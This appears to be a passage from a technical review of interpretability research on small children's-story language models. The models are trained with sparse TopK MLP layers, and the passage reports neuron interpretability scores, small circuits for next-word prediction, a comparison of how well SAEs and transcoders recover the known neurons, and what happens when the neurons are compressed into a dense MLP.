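Row $i$ of $V_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the neuron's key $k_i$, the input direction that makes it fire. Column $i$ of $V_{\mathrm{out}}$ is its value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. $S(x)$ is the set of $K$ neurons with the largest positive values. A TopK SAE has almost the same form, but it learns its directions from an already trained model. Here the directions are the model's own weights, trained only to predict the next token.

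The model has a width of 256, and the number of neurons per layer is a multiple $M$ of that width. The team trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven values of $M$ (from 1 to 64) and five limits ($K$ of 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). They trained each on 4.9 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

A simple formula fits the prediction loss across the grid fairly well:

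$$\mathcal{L} \approx 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The team calls this effect moderate. The full effect of sparsity is larger, because the sparse model with 8,192 neurons per layer only matches the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer and no limit on how many are active.

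The team chose 8,192 neurons and $K$ = 8 for the main experiments. In this model, 3.5% of neurons almost never fired, compared with 22.9% in a model with twice as many neurons and the same $K$. An average neuron in the chosen model fires on about one token in 1,000, close to the rate for the SAE latents that Anders labelled.

### What the neurons respond to

To score the neurons, the team picked 100 at random and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the examples that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

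| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model beats guessing by about 3.5 times as much as the dense model with the same loss does. Width alone explains little of the difference, since the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667.

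The dense baselines could have been stronger, though. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters. They found that neurons were about as interpretable as learned latents at their highest activations, but noticeably less so over their full range. They recommend keeping only the 64 or so most active neurons on each token before making such comparisons. The table doesn't include a dense story model treated this way.

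The team also read examples for 20 random neurons, four from each layer, and found a recognisable theme for each neuron. One fires on mentions of loud noises. Another fires on "listen" when a character did not listen, usually just before trouble starts. A third fires on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:".

One neuron in the middle layer is labeled as firing on the moral of the story. In all its strong and middling examples, it fires on the word "lesson", in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson". The words it promotes most are "day" and "that", which fits the common ending "learned a lesson that day". It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak value, on "that" in "She learned that playing with steel can be lots of fun". That sentence is hardly a moral, so the neuron may respond to the phrasing rather than the moral, and knowing exactly when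 it fires and what it adds does not settle which.

### Eleven neurons that predict "eat"

Eldan and Li had used the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" in their original tests. The sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.983 as the next word. To find the neurons responsible, the team ranked them by how much each affected this probability, then searched for small groups that could produce the prediction alone. Two ratios measure the result:

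$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

$P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability of "eat" with every neuron outside the group set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the group set to zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness $F$ of 1 and a completeness $C$ of 0.

A group of 11 neurons reached $F$ = 0.956 and $C$ = 0.198. With only these neurons, the model still gives "eat" a probability of about 0.94. Without them, the probability falls to about 0.19, while removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect.

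Neurons in the first layer fire on "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to names and to hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat". The team also set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal value, which made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and "spin", "point" and "wonder" more likely. This supports the hunger label, but a ReLU neuron can never take a negative value, so the test put the model in a state that no story would produce.

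The team repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Fourteen reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median across all the successful prompts was 12. The details vary considerably:

| Prompt | Next word | Neurons | $F$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to | eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner | table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
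| She put on her shoes and ran out the | door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |
| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves the word with 90% of its original probability. The team concludes that the model has redundant ways to reach the same answer. Attention may also account for much of the prediction, since the ablations test only MLP neurons. In that case, a list of the three neurons would explain the prediction poorly, even though the list has high faithfulness.

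These circuits are small, but the model gave every target word a probability of at least 0.8, and many of the prompts have one obvious ending. There are also few candidate neurons, since at most 40 fire on each token, or 400 across a ten-token prompt. Arora and colleagues needed on the order of 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is much larger and the task is more general. The team did not report a circuit search on the dense story model with the same loss, which would show how much the sparsity helps.

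### Transcoders

The main use of the sparse model is to compare SAEs with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output through a layer of latents, only a few of which are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trains it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

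An SAE on the same MLP would receive the output $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ and reconstruct it. Its latents describe what the output contains, but its weights don't show which inputs produced it. Each transcoder latent has an input direction that makes it fire and an output direction that it adds to the residual stream. The transcoder's weights therefore describe a possible way of computing the output, which makes circuits much easier to trace.

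*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation. However, a transcoder's description of an MLP's computation may be wrong, because the transcoder can match the MLP's outputs by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

An earlier attempt on a story model had gone badly. In *sparse mlp distillation*, Slava Chalnev trained a sparse network with 16,384 units to imitate the second MLP of the 33-million-parameter model, the same one that Anders studied. About 29% of the units had nearly the same output direction as one of the original neurons, or roughly one copy per neuron. The network relied mostly on these copies, which were no easier to interpret than the originals. Its reconstruction error was about three times that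 of an SAE with the same number of latents, and Chalnev, rating by hand, found the meanings of the SAE's latents clearer.

Nabeshima replied that the sparsity penalty was probably too low. In similar networks trained on a 4-layer story model, a higher penalty almost eliminated the copies. The networks recovered 81% to 96% of the loss, depending on the layer, and nearly all their active units seemed interpretable. The two results show how much a transcoder depends on its training settings, but neither could establish whether its units were the right ones.

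### Can an SAE recover the neurons?

In the sparse model, this question has a definite answer. The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active per token, to match the MLP. They then measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true value vectors $v_i$, using the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \, \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

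The measure is the average, over the $N$ true vectors, of each vector's similarity to its most similar latent direction $d_j$. It equals 1 if every true vector has an exact copy among the latents. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that language models normally have no true dictionary to use here, so researchers often substitute a larger learned one.

The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of a latent's squared length that lies along the true vector, which is about 22% at 0.465 and 50% at 0.709. In 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.24. The SAE therefore did better than chance, but its typical best match is closer to chance than to a copy of the neuron.

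The SAE's reconstruction error would not have revealed this. Its normalised squared error was 0.038, which most researchers would consider very good, and the transcoder's was 0.01. Experiments on synthetic data had already shown that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions, and this result shows the same problem in a model that writes English.

The measure has some gaps. One latent can be the closest match for several neurons, and latents that match nothing don't lower the score. The measure also ignores when latents fire, so it can't detect a latent that has the right output direction but fires on the wrong words.

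### Nesting did not help

The team repeated the test with other sparsity levels and two other designs, using three random seeds each:

| Design | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE match | Transcoder match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
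| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Nesting made recovery worse. The Matryoshka version had the lowest match for both methods, and its transcoder error was nearly four times that of the plain TopK version. BatchTopK barely changed the transcoder's match but lowered the SAE's.

This ranking matches the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where TopK also did best. That paper and the story model have the same lead author. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the opposite on their synthetic benchmark, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best.

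Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Most features in the benchmark belong to trees, so a general latent has a true general feature to match. The benchmark's SAEs also have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, because its designers assume that real SAEs are always too small. The SAEs in the story-model test have enough latents for every neuron, and the neurons may not form trees. The first latents of a Matryoshka SAE have to summarise the whole activation, and if no neuron does this, those latents will not match any neuron. The result is therefore evidence against using nesting to recover this model's neurons, but it is only weak evidence about whether nesting would preserve a general concept such as "female words" in tinymodel.

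### Does the test favour transcoders?

The sparse MLP has almost the same form as a TopK transcoder. A transcoder that learned the same keys and values would reproduce the MLP exactly, so the TopK transcoder may have an unfair advantage.

The team gives three replies. First, the transcoder has the harder learning problem, because it is not given the output it has to predict. Second, the SAE's assumption holds perfectly here, since every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list, and the SAE's decoder is large enough to hold the whole list. Third, the transcoder still outperformed the SAE when its sparsity rule differed from the model's. Its match was at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every row of the table.

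The second reply leaves out the encoder. Suppose the SAE's decoder already held all 8,192 true vectors, its encoder used the same directions, and the vectors pointed in random directions. If eight of them were active with a strength of 1, the highest inactive latent would have a value of about 0.67 because the vectors overlap. If one of the eight had a strength of only 0.5, the encoder would usually choose an inactive latent instead. Training could find better encoder weights, but a single pass can't separate every combination of overlapping vectors. The transcoder avoids this problem because it receives the MLP's input, where the true keys identify the active neurons exactly.

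The changes in the last reply are also small, because all the transcoders still multiply the input by one matrix, keep a few positive values and multiply by another matrix, just as the MLP does. The test shows convincingly that an SAE with the right size and sparsity can miss a model's units. It gives weaker evidence that transcoders would do better on an ordinary MLP, which isn't sparse in this way.

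A result from Shabalin and Piotrowski helps interpret the transcoder's 0.709. They trained a new MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart in the new MLP whose input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. Neurons with larger activations were more likely to have one. Since even an MLP with the same design did not recover every neuron, some of the transcoder's shortfall may come from the difficulty of training.

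The same study gives a reason to doubt that the result carries over to ordinary models. It compared two transcoders trained on Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds, each with about 32,000 latents. Roughly 9,800 latents from one run reappeared in the other, and about 7,600 of these closely matched a single neuron. The latents that matched no neuron varied much more between runs. Copying neurons counts as success in the sparse story model because its neurons are easy to interpret and are the units to be recovered. In an ordinary model, copying them may only reproduce the polysemantic neurons that the transcoder was supposed to replace, as Chalnev found.

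The team also overstates its explanation of why the transcoder won. They argue that an SAE can learn convenient directions that are not the model's own, but a transcoder "cannot resort to such solutions" because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. Olah had already constructed a counterexample, using a network that computes the absolute value of each input number with two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. When the training data contained many copies of one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder learned a latent for that exact input. Three ordinary latents then stopped firing on it, much as the "female words" latent stops firing on "Lily". The transcoder's output was still accurate, and it used one latent instead of three, but the original network had no special unit for this input.

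Olah calls the work preliminary, but it is relevant to children's stories because they so often repeat "Once upon a time". A transcoder could learn a latent for that phrase even if the MLP handles the words separately. In the toy network, the problem largely disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. The sparse story model would be good for testing this remedy because any latent without a matching neuron would be easy to find.

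The team suggests that methods covering several layers may also recover features more reliably. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, transcoders that could write to several later layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The result matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it.

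### Squeezing the neurons into a dense MLP

The team also used the sparse model to study what happens to known units when a network has too few neurons for them. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer, which has 8,192, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activity of every dense neuron when the sparse one fired. They repeated this in the other direction and counted how many neurons accounted for 80% of the total.

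Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron carried activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron had four unrelated functions: it promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The second number largely follows from the first. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is spread over 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons must help represent 160 sparse ones on average. The first number is more informative because 20 is only 2% of the dense neurons, which means the student stores each unit in a fairly small group.

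The same mixture appears in the weights. The team averaged the sparse neurons' vectors, weighting each by its contribution to a given dense neuron. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A polysemantic neuron in this network is therefore partly a blend of identifiable units, as the theory of superposition predicts.

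Sparse neurons that often fired together also shared more dense neurons. The team compares this to feature absorption, in which a specific unit fires in place of a general one, but the result shows only that related units overlap.

The experiment is a controlled model of compression, and ordinary training may work differently. The dense MLP learned only to copy a sparse teacher's outputs, whereas the MLP in a normal story model learns to predict text without such a teacher. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found.

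### How much of the truth is known

The team calls the neurons an "operational ground truth" in both a structural and a semantic sense. Structurally, the weights and activations show exactly which neurons fired and what each one added. Semantically, each neuron is interpretable and responds to one thing.

The structural claim is sound, but it covers only the MLPs. The residual stream also contains the token vectors and everything the attention steps have added, and the model has no list of known units for those. Nabeshima's female-words latent came from the residual stream, so it could not be checked directly against this model's known units.

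Knowing a model's units is different from knowing its algorithm. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow a chosen algorithm and prevented the parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output, so researchers know the correct circuit before they start. The team working on the story model had to search for the "eat" circuit and judge it by faithfulness and completeness, as they would in any other model.

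The semantic claim depends mostly on a language model's scores. The near-random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored almost as well as trained ones, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a unit is meaningful. The story model's score is more convincing because the dense baselines scored much lower. But those baselines were all trained and had no TopK rule, so an untrained model with the rule would be a useful control. A neuron that fires on only one token in 1,000 might respond to just one or two words and be easy to describe even with random weights.

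Sparsity during training might also cause absorption inside the model itself, although this is a theoretical argument that the team did not test. Suppose the model could use one neuron for "female" and another for "Lily". Both would have to fire on "Lily", taking up two of the eight places. If the Lily neuron's value vector also included the "female" direction, the "female" neuron would not need to fire, which would free a place for another neuron. Training might then produce a "female" neuron that does not fire on "Lily", for the same reason that SAE training produces such latents.

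The pressure toward absorption could be weaker in the story model than in an SAE, because the model is trained to predict words, and treating all female names alike may help it do so. If absorption does occur, the neurons would still be the model's true units, but they would not match the categories people expect. An SAE that reproduced the absorption would score well for recovery, while a Matryoshka SAE that restored the general concept would score lower. This could be another reason for the poor Matryoshka results.

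Researchers could easily check this idea with the released models by finding neurons that respond to female words at $K$ = 8 and $K$ = 64 and counting the names each one misses. If they miss fewer names at $K$ = 64, when more neurons can fire, the limit on active neurons is probably responsible. All 35 models share one random seed and one order of training data, so researchers would need new training runs to find out whether the same units appear each time.

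The authors describe the model's small scale as a limitation. It has five layers and a width of 256, and it learned only from children's stories, so its neurons specialise in surface patterns of grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. The authors don't expect a model this small to represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or connections across long passages. They propose training a larger version, using the formula for width and sparsity as a guide.
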